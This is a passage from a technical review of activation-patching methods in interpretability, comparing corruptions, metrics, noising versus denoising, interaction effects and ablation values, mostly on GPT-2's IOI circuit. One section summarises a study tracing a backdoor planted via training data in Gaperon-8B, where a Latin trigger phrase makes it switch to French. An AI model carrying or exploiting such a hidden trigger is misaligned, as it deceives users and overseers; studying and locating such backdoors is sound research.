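The metric also contributes, as it did when Vig and colleagues summed the effects of single neurons. Suppose two layers each add 1 to the logit of an answer whose probability starts at 8%. Either layer alone raises the probability to 19%, a gain of 11 points, but both together raise it to 39%, a gain of 31 points rather than 22. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the window's peak was typically at least 20% higher across the tested combinations of metric and corruption.

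The peak that Meng and colleagues found therefore reflects the combined effect of a block of layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows of layers only if the single-layer effects are small.

### Which heads turn up in the IOI task

For the IOI task, the researchers took sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and changed only the second "John", either replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or adding noise to its embedding. They then restored one attention head at a time and averaged the results over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

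The table lists the detected heads by layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Restoring a helpful head moves the output towards the clean run, and restoring a harmful one moves it away.

| Corruption of the second "John" | Metric | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replaced by "Mary" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
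| Replaced by "Mary" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All these heads are among the 26 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found with path patching, but no version of the experiment found more than eight of the 26.

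Head 0.10 is the clearest sign that noise distorts the results. On ordinary prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, which helps the model. Under noise, it appears harmful. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears.

The name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to, also behave differently under the two corruptions. On clean prompts they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", they attend to "John" in the same way, so the mechanism still works but produces the other name. Under noise they give "Mary" 0.26 and "John" 0.21.

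An intact model that can't tell which name repeats would also be expected to produce a split like this, so a further test is more informative. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, so restoring their values should bring back the clean answer. It did when the prompt had been corrupted by replacing a name, with a normalized score of 1.04, but the score was only 0.49 when the prompt had been corrupted with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that other corrupted information still reaches the name movers, though they call their evidence tentative.

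They also compared the corruptions on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. Replacing 45 with 01 pointed to heads that earlier studies had found with more elaborate methods, while adding noise gave scattered results. When measured by logit difference, three of the five helpful heads were the same for both corruptions, so the researchers' description of the two sets as mostly disjoint seems too strong for that metric.

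### Noise in a model with eight billion parameters

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, made a similar comparison in Gaperon-8B. This model switches from English to French when its prompt contains a three-word Latin phrase that its developers planted in the training data. The researchers corrupted the phrase's nine tokens with noise or replaced them with random common words such as "the" and "of", using the same 30 prompts for both. They then restored the residual stream at the last position.

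At layers 7, 15 and 31 (counting from 0), the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, the restored state recovered 1% of the effect when the corruption was noise and 47% when it was ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues think that heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to combine information from the rest of the phrase, and that noise leaves no usable information there. In 6 of 10 test cases, the model given noise produced broken text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code.

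They conclude that the structure of their circuit does not depend on the corruption. The results for the later layers support this. Their claim that the signal builds up mainly around layers 4 and 5 is less well supported, because with ordinary words almost half of the effect was already there at layer 3.

### Why the altered word matters

Every version of the IOI experiment in the table missed two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. Zhang and Nanda found them by corrupting the two names in the opening clause instead, either replacing them with unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to", or adding noise to them. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric then detected all three name movers, but none of the six detected the S-inhibition heads.

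This is probably because changing just the second "John" leaves "Mary" in the prompt and only misdirects the name movers' attention. Restoring one S-inhibition head would then redirect several name movers at once and have a large effect, while restoring one name mover would correct only that head's output, which may not be enough to pass the threshold.

When the opening names change, "Mary" does not appear in the prompt. An S-inhibition head can still steer attention to the right position, but the name there is now "Bob". Only the saved output of a name mover contains "Mary", so only restoring a name mover can raise the logit for "Mary". Both experiments involve the same circuit but trace different information through it. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens wherever a task allows.

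### Designing a corrupted prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the IOI sentence and the property that each one traces. The last column, added here, shows what the clean and corrupted prompts have in common, which patching between them cannot detect. The clean prompt is "John and Mary … John", with the answer "Mary".

| Corrupted prompt | What patching traces | What both prompts share |
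|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The identity of the names | The first name repeats |
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity and position of the indirect object | The two names in the opening clause |
| Mary and John … Mary | The identity of the indirect object but not its position | The indirect object comes second |
| John and Mary … Alice | The fact that a name repeats | The two names in the opening clause |
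| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything specific to these names and their repetition | The grammar, and the need for a name at the end |

Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt when exploring, since these show what each component responds to. To confirm a complete circuit, a researcher should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, fixes the corrupted version of every prompt in advance, arguing that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

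Two alterations to a prompt can even change the model's answer in the same way and still give different patching scores. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied questions with four lettered options, such as "(A) white". They moved either the correct letter to another option or the correct content to another letter. Both changes should make the model answer with a different letter.

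They then copied the residual stream at the line break after an option into the option with the same letter in the corrupted prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this scored 0.937 when the letter had moved but 0.178 when the content had moved. In Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.717 when the letter had moved and 0.910 when the content had moved. Wong and colleagues infer that the state after an option depends more on the surrounding content in Llama than in Qwen. They would not have seen this difference with only one kind of corrupted prompt.

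### When different results reflect the same mechanism

A different list of components does not always mean a different computation. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ESM-3, a transformer trained on protein sequences instead of text. Each test protein contained a segment that occurred twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to recover it from the other.

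They corrupted the other copy in four ways: replacing every amino acid with its most similar alternative, replacing half of them with their least similar alternatives, shuffling the segment, and hiding it entirely. For each method, they estimated the components' importance from gradients and added the highest-ranked ones until the circuit recovered 85% of the model's performance.

Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits, and the larger circuits from the other corruptions mostly contained them. Circuits found with one corruption were also about as faithful under another. Shuffling also found 83% of the individual neurons found with similar replacements. For this task, the choice of corruption mainly affected how many extra components the search included.

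In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a single task, continuing a repeated sequence, and varied how common the words in the prompts were. They ran the ACDC search 75 times on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits it found for common and rare words had different connections. But connections found for only one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

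Repeated searches on words of the same frequency also returned different circuits. Part of the variation therefore comes from the search, which selects among interchangeable connections. Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that the model uses two mechanisms.

This also applies to the IOI results. Corrupting the prompt with noise picks out different heads than replacing the names does, but that alone doesn't show that the model solves the two prompts differently. The change in the name movers' attention is better evidence because it shows what the heads were doing.

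### Five ways to score a patch

The metric determines how large a component's effect appears. The definitions below use the IOI sentence with the answer "Mary". These metrics score a single next token, so longer answers need other measures.

| Metric | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit of Mary − logit of John | Rises if the patch only lowers "John" |
| Log probability | log P(Mary) | Hardly changes once "Mary" is nearly certain |
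| Probability | P(Mary) | Depends heavily on the starting value |
| Accuracy or rank | Whether "Mary" is the top token, or its place in the ranking | Ignores any change that leaves the order intact |
| KL divergence | Sum over all tokens of P(clean) × log(P(clean) / P(patched)) | Reacts to changes that have nothing to do with the task |

Suppose a patch adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and changes no other logit. The logit difference always rises by 2, but the change in the other metrics depends on how likely "Mary" was before the patch.

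| Starting probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | +1.3 points | +1.99 | Still wrong |
| 27% | 73% | +46 points | +1.00 | Wrong to right |
| 98% | 99.7% | +1.7 points | +0.02 | Still right |

The last column assumes that another token was ahead at 27%. Someone looking at accuracy would conclude that the patch matters only in the middle row. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploration because it rises by the same amount in every row. Accuracy is better for checking a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model still answers correctly.

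The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both candidates' logits equally. A head that promotes all names would increase the probability of "Mary" without helping the model choose between Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head does not belong in the IOI circuit.

KL divergence, by contrast, covers the whole vocabulary, which is useful when there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with. But on IOI prompts, roughly half the weight in its sum falls on tokens other than the correct name.

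The choice of metric also affects the main finding about factual recall. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers at every subject token and compared the total effect at the last one with the total at the middle ones.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used to corrupt the prompts and the effect was measured by logit difference, the middle subject tokens together had more effect than the last subject token. Meng and colleagues had inferred from probabilities that the last subject token was especially important, but this importance is much weaker when measured by logit difference. Geva and colleagues' attention knockouts also suggested that the last subject token was important, but they too measured probability.

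### A harmful head that probability misses

Head 11.10 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. When the corrupted prompt replaced the second "John" with "Mary", activation patching detected this head using logit difference as the metric, but not using probability.

In that corrupted run, "Mary" has an average probability of only 0.03 as the answer. Since a probability can't fall below zero, restoring a harmful head can lower it by 0.03 at most. The average effect across all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the threshold for a harmful head was

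0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027.

A head would have had to remove 90% of the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 removed 0.022, nearly three quarters of it, and was not detected. Under noise, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.13, so the probability could fall further, and the same metric detected the head.

A more thorough corruption makes the problem worse. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the original answer had a probability of 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detectable using probability. Both were still detectable using the logit difference, because a logit has no lower limit.

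Dividing by the starting probability does not solve the problem, because it inflates changes that start from very small probabilities. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J used a metric based on relative changes, under which a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% scores 10 and a rise from 10% to 11% scores 0.1. Zhang and Nanda reproduced that study's very sharp peak using prompts corrupted by replacing their numbers, and attribute it largely to the tiny probabilities in the denominator.

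### When damage looks like recovery

The logit difference can also mislead by moving towards its clean value when a patch has restored nothing. In the corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely disrupts the computation tends to lower that answer's logit and reduce its lead over the correct answer.

In the earlier invented example, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" was 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that wrecked the model so thoroughly that every token had the same logit would bring the difference to 0, with a normalized score of

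(0 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.43.

If the two runs have differences of 4 and −4, the score is exactly 0.5. A moderately high score is therefore weak evidence of recovery until the researcher has looked at the two answers separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend.

*Test, then Route* (2026), which examines how models follow conditional rules, reports both the normalized logit difference and how often a patch changes the answer. It counts a change only if the two permitted answers still have a combined probability of at least 30%, which excludes patches that destroy the output.

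*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct option's logit with the average logit of all four options. This metric detects components that work by suppressing wrong answers, and it doesn't depend on a single wrong option. But it can rise when a patch damages the wrong options.

A normalized score also requires a large enough gap between the clean and corrupted scores. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps only pairs whose clean score is positive and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5, so its results apply only to prompts that the model already handles well.

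### How much the metric changes in practice

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) used two different scores to search for the connections involved in one memorization task. The search returned 141 connections with a faithfulness of 0.95 when it used the logit difference, and 332 connections with a faithfulness of 0.89 when it used only the logit of the memorized token. A single logit also responds to components that raise the logits of many tokens at once, which may explain the larger circuit. Both faithfulness figures are based on the logit difference, so they are not a neutral comparison of the two scores.

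In other cases the metric hardly matters. Sun and colleagues looked for components of Llama-3.1-8B that make it follow an instruction to write in capital letters. They scored each component by KL divergence and by how closely an internal state pointed in their instruction direction. The two metrics produced heat maps that looked nearly identical.

Computing another metric takes little extra time once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest recording several for every patch. Agreement among the metrics is stronger evidence than any one alone. When the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

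## Breaking and restoring a behaviour: why the two directions disagree

Zhang and Nanda restored heads one at a time and never detected more than eight of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found the 26 heads in the noising direction, using path patching to break connections in a clean run. Path patching accounts for some of the difference, but restoring a behaviour and breaking it are also different tests, and one can detect a component that the other misses.

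### Sufficient and necessary, relative to two runs

Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. An activation can pass either test without passing the other.

"Sufficient" and "necessary" apply only to the two runs that the researcher compares. In denoising, "sufficient" means that the patched component is enough when combined with everything the corrupted prompt shares with the clean one. In noising, the rest of the network starts from the clean prompt, so "necessary" means that an otherwise intact network can't do without the component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a patching score is an average over prompts, while a claim of necessity is about what would have happened on a particular input. Showing that one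 set of components can change the output also doesn't rule out that another set could do the same.

Researchers also differ on how large an effect must be for a component to count as necessary. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component necessary for grammatical agreement only if replacing its output with an average brings the model's preference for the correct form close to zero. By that standard, a head that supplies a third of the preference isn't necessary, although noising would easily detect it.

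### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement using an example with three components, A, B and C, where only C feeds the output. C needs both A and B if it is an AND gate, but only one of them if it is an OR gate.

| Patched component | AND, denoising | AND, noising | OR, denoising | OR, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | No effect | Breaks the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | No effect |
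| C | Restores the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |

Restoring A in an AND gate does nothing because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A in an OR gate does nothing because B is still clean. Noising therefore finds all three parts of the AND gate but only C in the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. (The passage on OR gates in their paper twice has "denoising" where it should have "noising".)

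Conmy and colleagues built an OR gate into a tiny transformer with two heads, whose outputs *x* and *y* combine as

1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. When both heads output 1, the result is 1. Zeroing one head leaves 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, and only zeroing both brings the result to 0. Their search algorithm ACDC, which works by noising, kept just one of the two heads.

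### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Real circuits have several steps, and a patch at a late step carries the results of the earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component matters, and the corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

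Noising finds both embeddings, the head and the neuron, which make up the whole circuit, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output supplies "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random second word. Restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves the first word random. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer because its activation from the clean run already reflects the head's output and both embeddings.

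The same difference appears when a researcher patches single connections. When denoising, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to recover the behaviour. When noising, the researcher has to keep those two connections and the one from the head to the neuron clean while corrupting everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, while noising can outline all of it.

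The result also depends on the corrupted prompt, even though the circuit stays the same. Suppose the researcher replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace". Restoring the head's output is now sufficient to bring back "Prize", because the neuron already receives the right second word. The embedding of "Peace" no longer appears necessary, because it is the same in both runs.

### The interaction term

Most effects are a matter of degree, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive exactly how far the two directions differ. Let *a* be the clean input, *a*′ the corrupted input and M the component. Y(*a*) is the score in the clean run, and Y(*a*, M(*a*′)) is the score when the model runs on *a* but M takes the value it has on *a*′. Then

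noising effect = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*, M(*a*′))

denoising effect = Y(*a*′, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*′).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the interaction effect:

INT = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*′, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a*′)) + Y(*a*′),

and therefore

noising effect = denoising effect + INT.

INT is how much the component's effect grows when the rest of the network changes from corrupted to clean. Suppose the clean score is 3 and the corrupted score is 0. The component can be one input of an OR gate, one input of an AND gate, or a part that adds 1 to the score regardless of the other components.

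| Component | Score after denoising | Score after noising | INT | Noising effect = denoising effect + INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR input | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3 | 0 = 3 − 3 |
| AND input | 0 | 0 | 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3 | 3 = 0 + 3 |
| Additive part | 1 | 2 | 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 | 1 = 1 + 0 |

The names of these quantities are confusing, so readers have to check a paper's formula to know which effect a term refers to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". But Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001, defined it with the input held at *a*′, which makes it the denoising effect.

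Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the denoising effect as the part that flows only through the component, and the noising effect as that part plus an interaction. But the formula is symmetrical, since exchanging the labels "clean" and "corrupted" leaves INT unchanged and swaps the sizes of the two effects. The denoising effect also depends on the rest of the network, which is corrupted in that case. It seems safer to treat the two numbers as the effects of one component in two settings.

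### Why some prompt pairs show almost no interaction

Information can always bypass a component in a transformer, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it and other heads work alongside it. Interaction arises when later layers combine the component's output with this bypass in some way other than adding. Suppose the score is *m* × *b*, where *m* comes from the component and *b* from the bypass, and that *m* rises from 1 to 3 and *b* from 2 to 6 between the corrupted and the clean run. The noising effect is 18 − 6 = 12, the denoising effect is 6 − 2 = 4, and

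INT = 12 − 4 = 8 = (3 − 1) × (6 − 2).

Halving both distances would reduce INT to 2, a quarter of its value. If the score were *m* + *b*, INT would be zero at any distance.

The general formula has the same form:

INT = δ(M)ᵀ *H* δ(B).

Here δ(M) is the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs, δ(B) is the same difference for the bypass, and *H* is the average curvature of the downstream computation. INT is zero if either difference is zero or if the downstream computation just adds the two contributions. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from one run's value to the other's, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as expected from the formula when only one of the two differences changes.

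This explains an observation by Vig and colleagues, who found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to roughly the total effect. With INT included, the full sum is

total effect = denoising effect + direct effect + INT.

Their attention experiments changed only "she" to "he", so both differences were small and INT had little room to grow.

To see how much the direction matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by their effect in each direction and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the heads are in the same order in both rankings.

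| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Later year, the starting year's ending replaced by 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger models the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for the year task (GPT-2 XL). Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. However, the prompts in the year task differ by only two digits, so the number of altered words is a poor guide to how far the activations move or how nonlinearly the later layers respond. Many heads also have effects close to zero, so some of the disagreement may be in the ranking of heads that hardly matter.

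Interactions are much rarer in the artificial models that researchers use to check their methods. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Of 129 such programs in one benchmark, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs. A method that recovers the right components in these models has therefore barely been tested on the interactions that make noising and denoising disagree in GPT-2.

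### The same head in both directions

The two directions also disagree about the heads that matter most for IOI. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head using 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the corrupted prompt in each pair contained unrelated names. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for six of the heads, rounded to two decimals.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect |
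|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads when denoising but only the twelfth largest when noising. Head 9.6 drops from second to 142nd and appears harmful when noising, because corrupting it raises the logit difference. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring the induction head barely changes the logit difference, while corrupting it lowers the difference by more than one logit.

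The near-zero values arise because redirecting attention can't help when "Mary" is missing from the prompt, as in Zhang and Nanda's test with new opening names. A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the highest denoising effects would lose eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. Ranking by noising effect would keep all nine but move several backup heads far down the list.

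Choosing a prompt pair with little interaction doesn't solve this. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the two rankings nearly agree, but noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. The two directions can agree because both miss the same components.

The denoising effect also varied widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

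### When single scores do not add up

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then remove or keep them in groups. For two components A and B,

effect of corrupting both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effects of ablating MLP layers combine in GPT-2 small, using layers that help complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This positive cross-interaction means that each layer matters more when the other is gone, so their functions partly overlap. The cross-interaction for MLP 0 and MLP 1 was −0.286, as expected if MLP 1 depends on MLP 0's output.

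The signs are easy to misread because the cross-interaction between a gate's two inputs has the opposite sign to INT. Corrupting either input of an OR gate alone doesn't change the output, but corrupting both lowers it by 3, so the cross-interaction is +3. Corrupting either input of an AND gate alone lowers the output by 3, and corrupting both also lowers it by 3, so the cross-interaction is −3. INT is positive when a component matters more with the rest of the network clean, while a cross-interaction is positive when a component matters more with the other one corrupted.

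Gates don't cover every case either. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 makes the induction heads less useful and halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7. A single score for each head can't distinguish these two relationships.

With more than two components, every larger group also has a term. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million groups of two or more, so nobody can measure them all.

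These terms can make a larger intervention do less damage than a smaller one. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger intervention did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so corrupting all of them gives the final position exactly the state it has in the three-name run. The drop of 3.68 is therefore the whole difference between the two runs. Corrupting only the circuit lowers the logit difference further because the remaining 118 heads still process the original names and now favour the wrong one. Corrupting those 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted.

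The problem also occurs outside language models. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which examines models trained on gene activity, compares the total effect with the sum of single-component effects. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the two differed by more than sampling error could explain, and the median lower bound on the gap was 72.5% of the total effect. A simple chain can also produce such a gap, without any complicated interaction. If A acts only through B, patching either one alone produces the full effect, so the sum is twice the total.

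### Two rocks and a boulder

Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the trouble with OR gates is a version of an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis formalized in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test neither rock is a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A researcher who corrupts one component at a time would likewise overlook two components that are each enough to produce the behaviour.

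If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, Billy's rock has no effect, though it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, and Mueller gives the backup heads in the IOI circuit as an example. Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found and removed one component can check whether others now have an effect. In overdetermination, two causes act at once and removing either one alone has no effect, so there is no obvious place to start looking.

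Another of Mueller's examples is a causal chain in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, in a language model, component A can affect B, and B can affect the output, even though patching A changes the output very little. A search that keeps only components that affect the output can therefore miss the steps that produce B.

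Mueller found such a gap in Pythia-70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study had identified a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number but had found nothing feeding into it. When Mueller used that feature's activity as the metric instead of the model's output, the same search found a chain of features leading up to it, first for particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Using an internal metric has a drawback, since the search also returned features specific to the texts used, such as one for numbered citations.

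Mueller recommends patching in both directions and, more generally, activating components where they are normally inactive as well as suppressing them where they are active. The paper also concedes that nobody had yet shown two simultaneous and fully redundant causes in a large language model. Causes in a network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect alone. The overlap between MLP 1 and MLP 2 is likewise only partial, since their individual scores understate their combined effect but still show that each layer contributes.

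### Using the disagreement to sort connections

If noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, comparing their results should show which connections belong to which kind of gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. An ADDER is a component whose inputs contribute separately, like the additive part in the earlier table.

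They tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. Some of this follows from how they assigned the labels, since a connection that noising doesn't detect will necessarily do little damage when removed alone. Comparing one removal with two is more informative for the AND and ADDER gates. OR gates mostly joined heads that have the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND gates joined heads with different roles.

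A faithful circuit, which reproduces the behaviour, needs all the inputs of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. These requirements are swapped for a complete circuit, whose removal destroys the behaviour. Removing circuits found in both directions did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. But the circuits found in both directions were no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage.

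The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the larger circuit and be mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections. The labels also depend on the search method. Greedy searches returned roughly equal numbers of the three kinds, while methods that learn which connections to keep returned far more ADDERs. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common each gate is in the model.

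### Scoring removal and recovery on the same heads

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combine the two kinds of test while choosing components. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured how the count changed the model's preference between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct, so the comparison is between high and low counts of B rather than between clean and corrupted prompts.

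Let Δ be the difference in preference between the two counts. For a set of heads,

removal score = 1 − |Δ after ablating the heads| / |Δ|

recovery score = 1 − |Δ − change caused by patching| / |Δ|.

For recovery, they replace the heads' outputs with those heads' average outputs from the other count, in both directions, and average the two scores. A score of 1 is perfect, and overshooting lowers the score. Their search adds heads one at a time, up to 12, to raise the mean of the removal and recovery scores. It evaluates each new head together with those already chosen, so it accounts for interactions that single-head scores miss.

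The number of heads depended heavily on the order of the symbols. When the Bs came first, one head gave a removal score of 0.906 and a recovery score of 0.974. When the Cs came first, all 12 heads reached only 0.655 and 0.759. A set of heads that does better on one score can also do worse on the other. Compared with sets of the same size from Li and colleagues' "sensitivity-only" baseline, the combined search raised recovery by 0.083 to 0.111 in three of the four arrangements but lowered removal by 0.018 to 0.049.

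Patching the single head from high to low count scored 0.998, which implies a score of 0.950 for the reverse. The two directions nearly agree here, but the search favoured heads that score well in both.

Some of the heads' influence carried over to ordinary language. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using symbol prompts with yes/no answers, then ablated them while the model judged which of two states more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The experiment doesn't show whether these heads help weigh the reports or merely help produce "yes" and "no".

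Li and colleagues use "necessity" and "sufficiency" only as names for these two tests. The unselected heads and all the later layers keep running during a recovery patch, so one head's score of 0.974 doesn't mean that it could produce the preference without them.

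## Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values: what replaces a removed component

A researcher who removes an activation to break a behaviour must replace it with another value, and the measured damage depends on that value as well as on the component. Michel and colleagues used zeros, Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with averages over three-name prompts, and the ACDC search copies values from a corrupted run.

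### Six replacement values

Let A(*x*) be a component's output on the prompt *x*. Let *x*′ be another prompt drawn at random from the same task, and π(*x*) a counterfactual version of *x* written by a researcher. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares six replacements for A(*x*).

| Replacement | Value | Depends on *x*? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | Average of A(*x*′) over the task's prompts | No |
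| Counterfactual mean | Average of A(π(*x*′)) | No |
| Random prompt | A(*x*′) for one random *x*′ | No |
| Paired counterfactual | A(π(*x*)) | Yes |
| Optimal constant | The constant *a*\* with the lowest expected loss | No |

Li and Janson use "total ablation" for a replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt *x*, because it gives later layers no information about *x*. Using a value from the paired counterfactual π(*x*) is only a partial ablation, since π(*x*) usually shares most of its words with *x*. Many papers use "resample ablation" whether the value comes from a random prompt or a paired one, so readers have to check which was used.

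Recent papers still use different replacement values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses means, while *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses a matched corrupted prompt.

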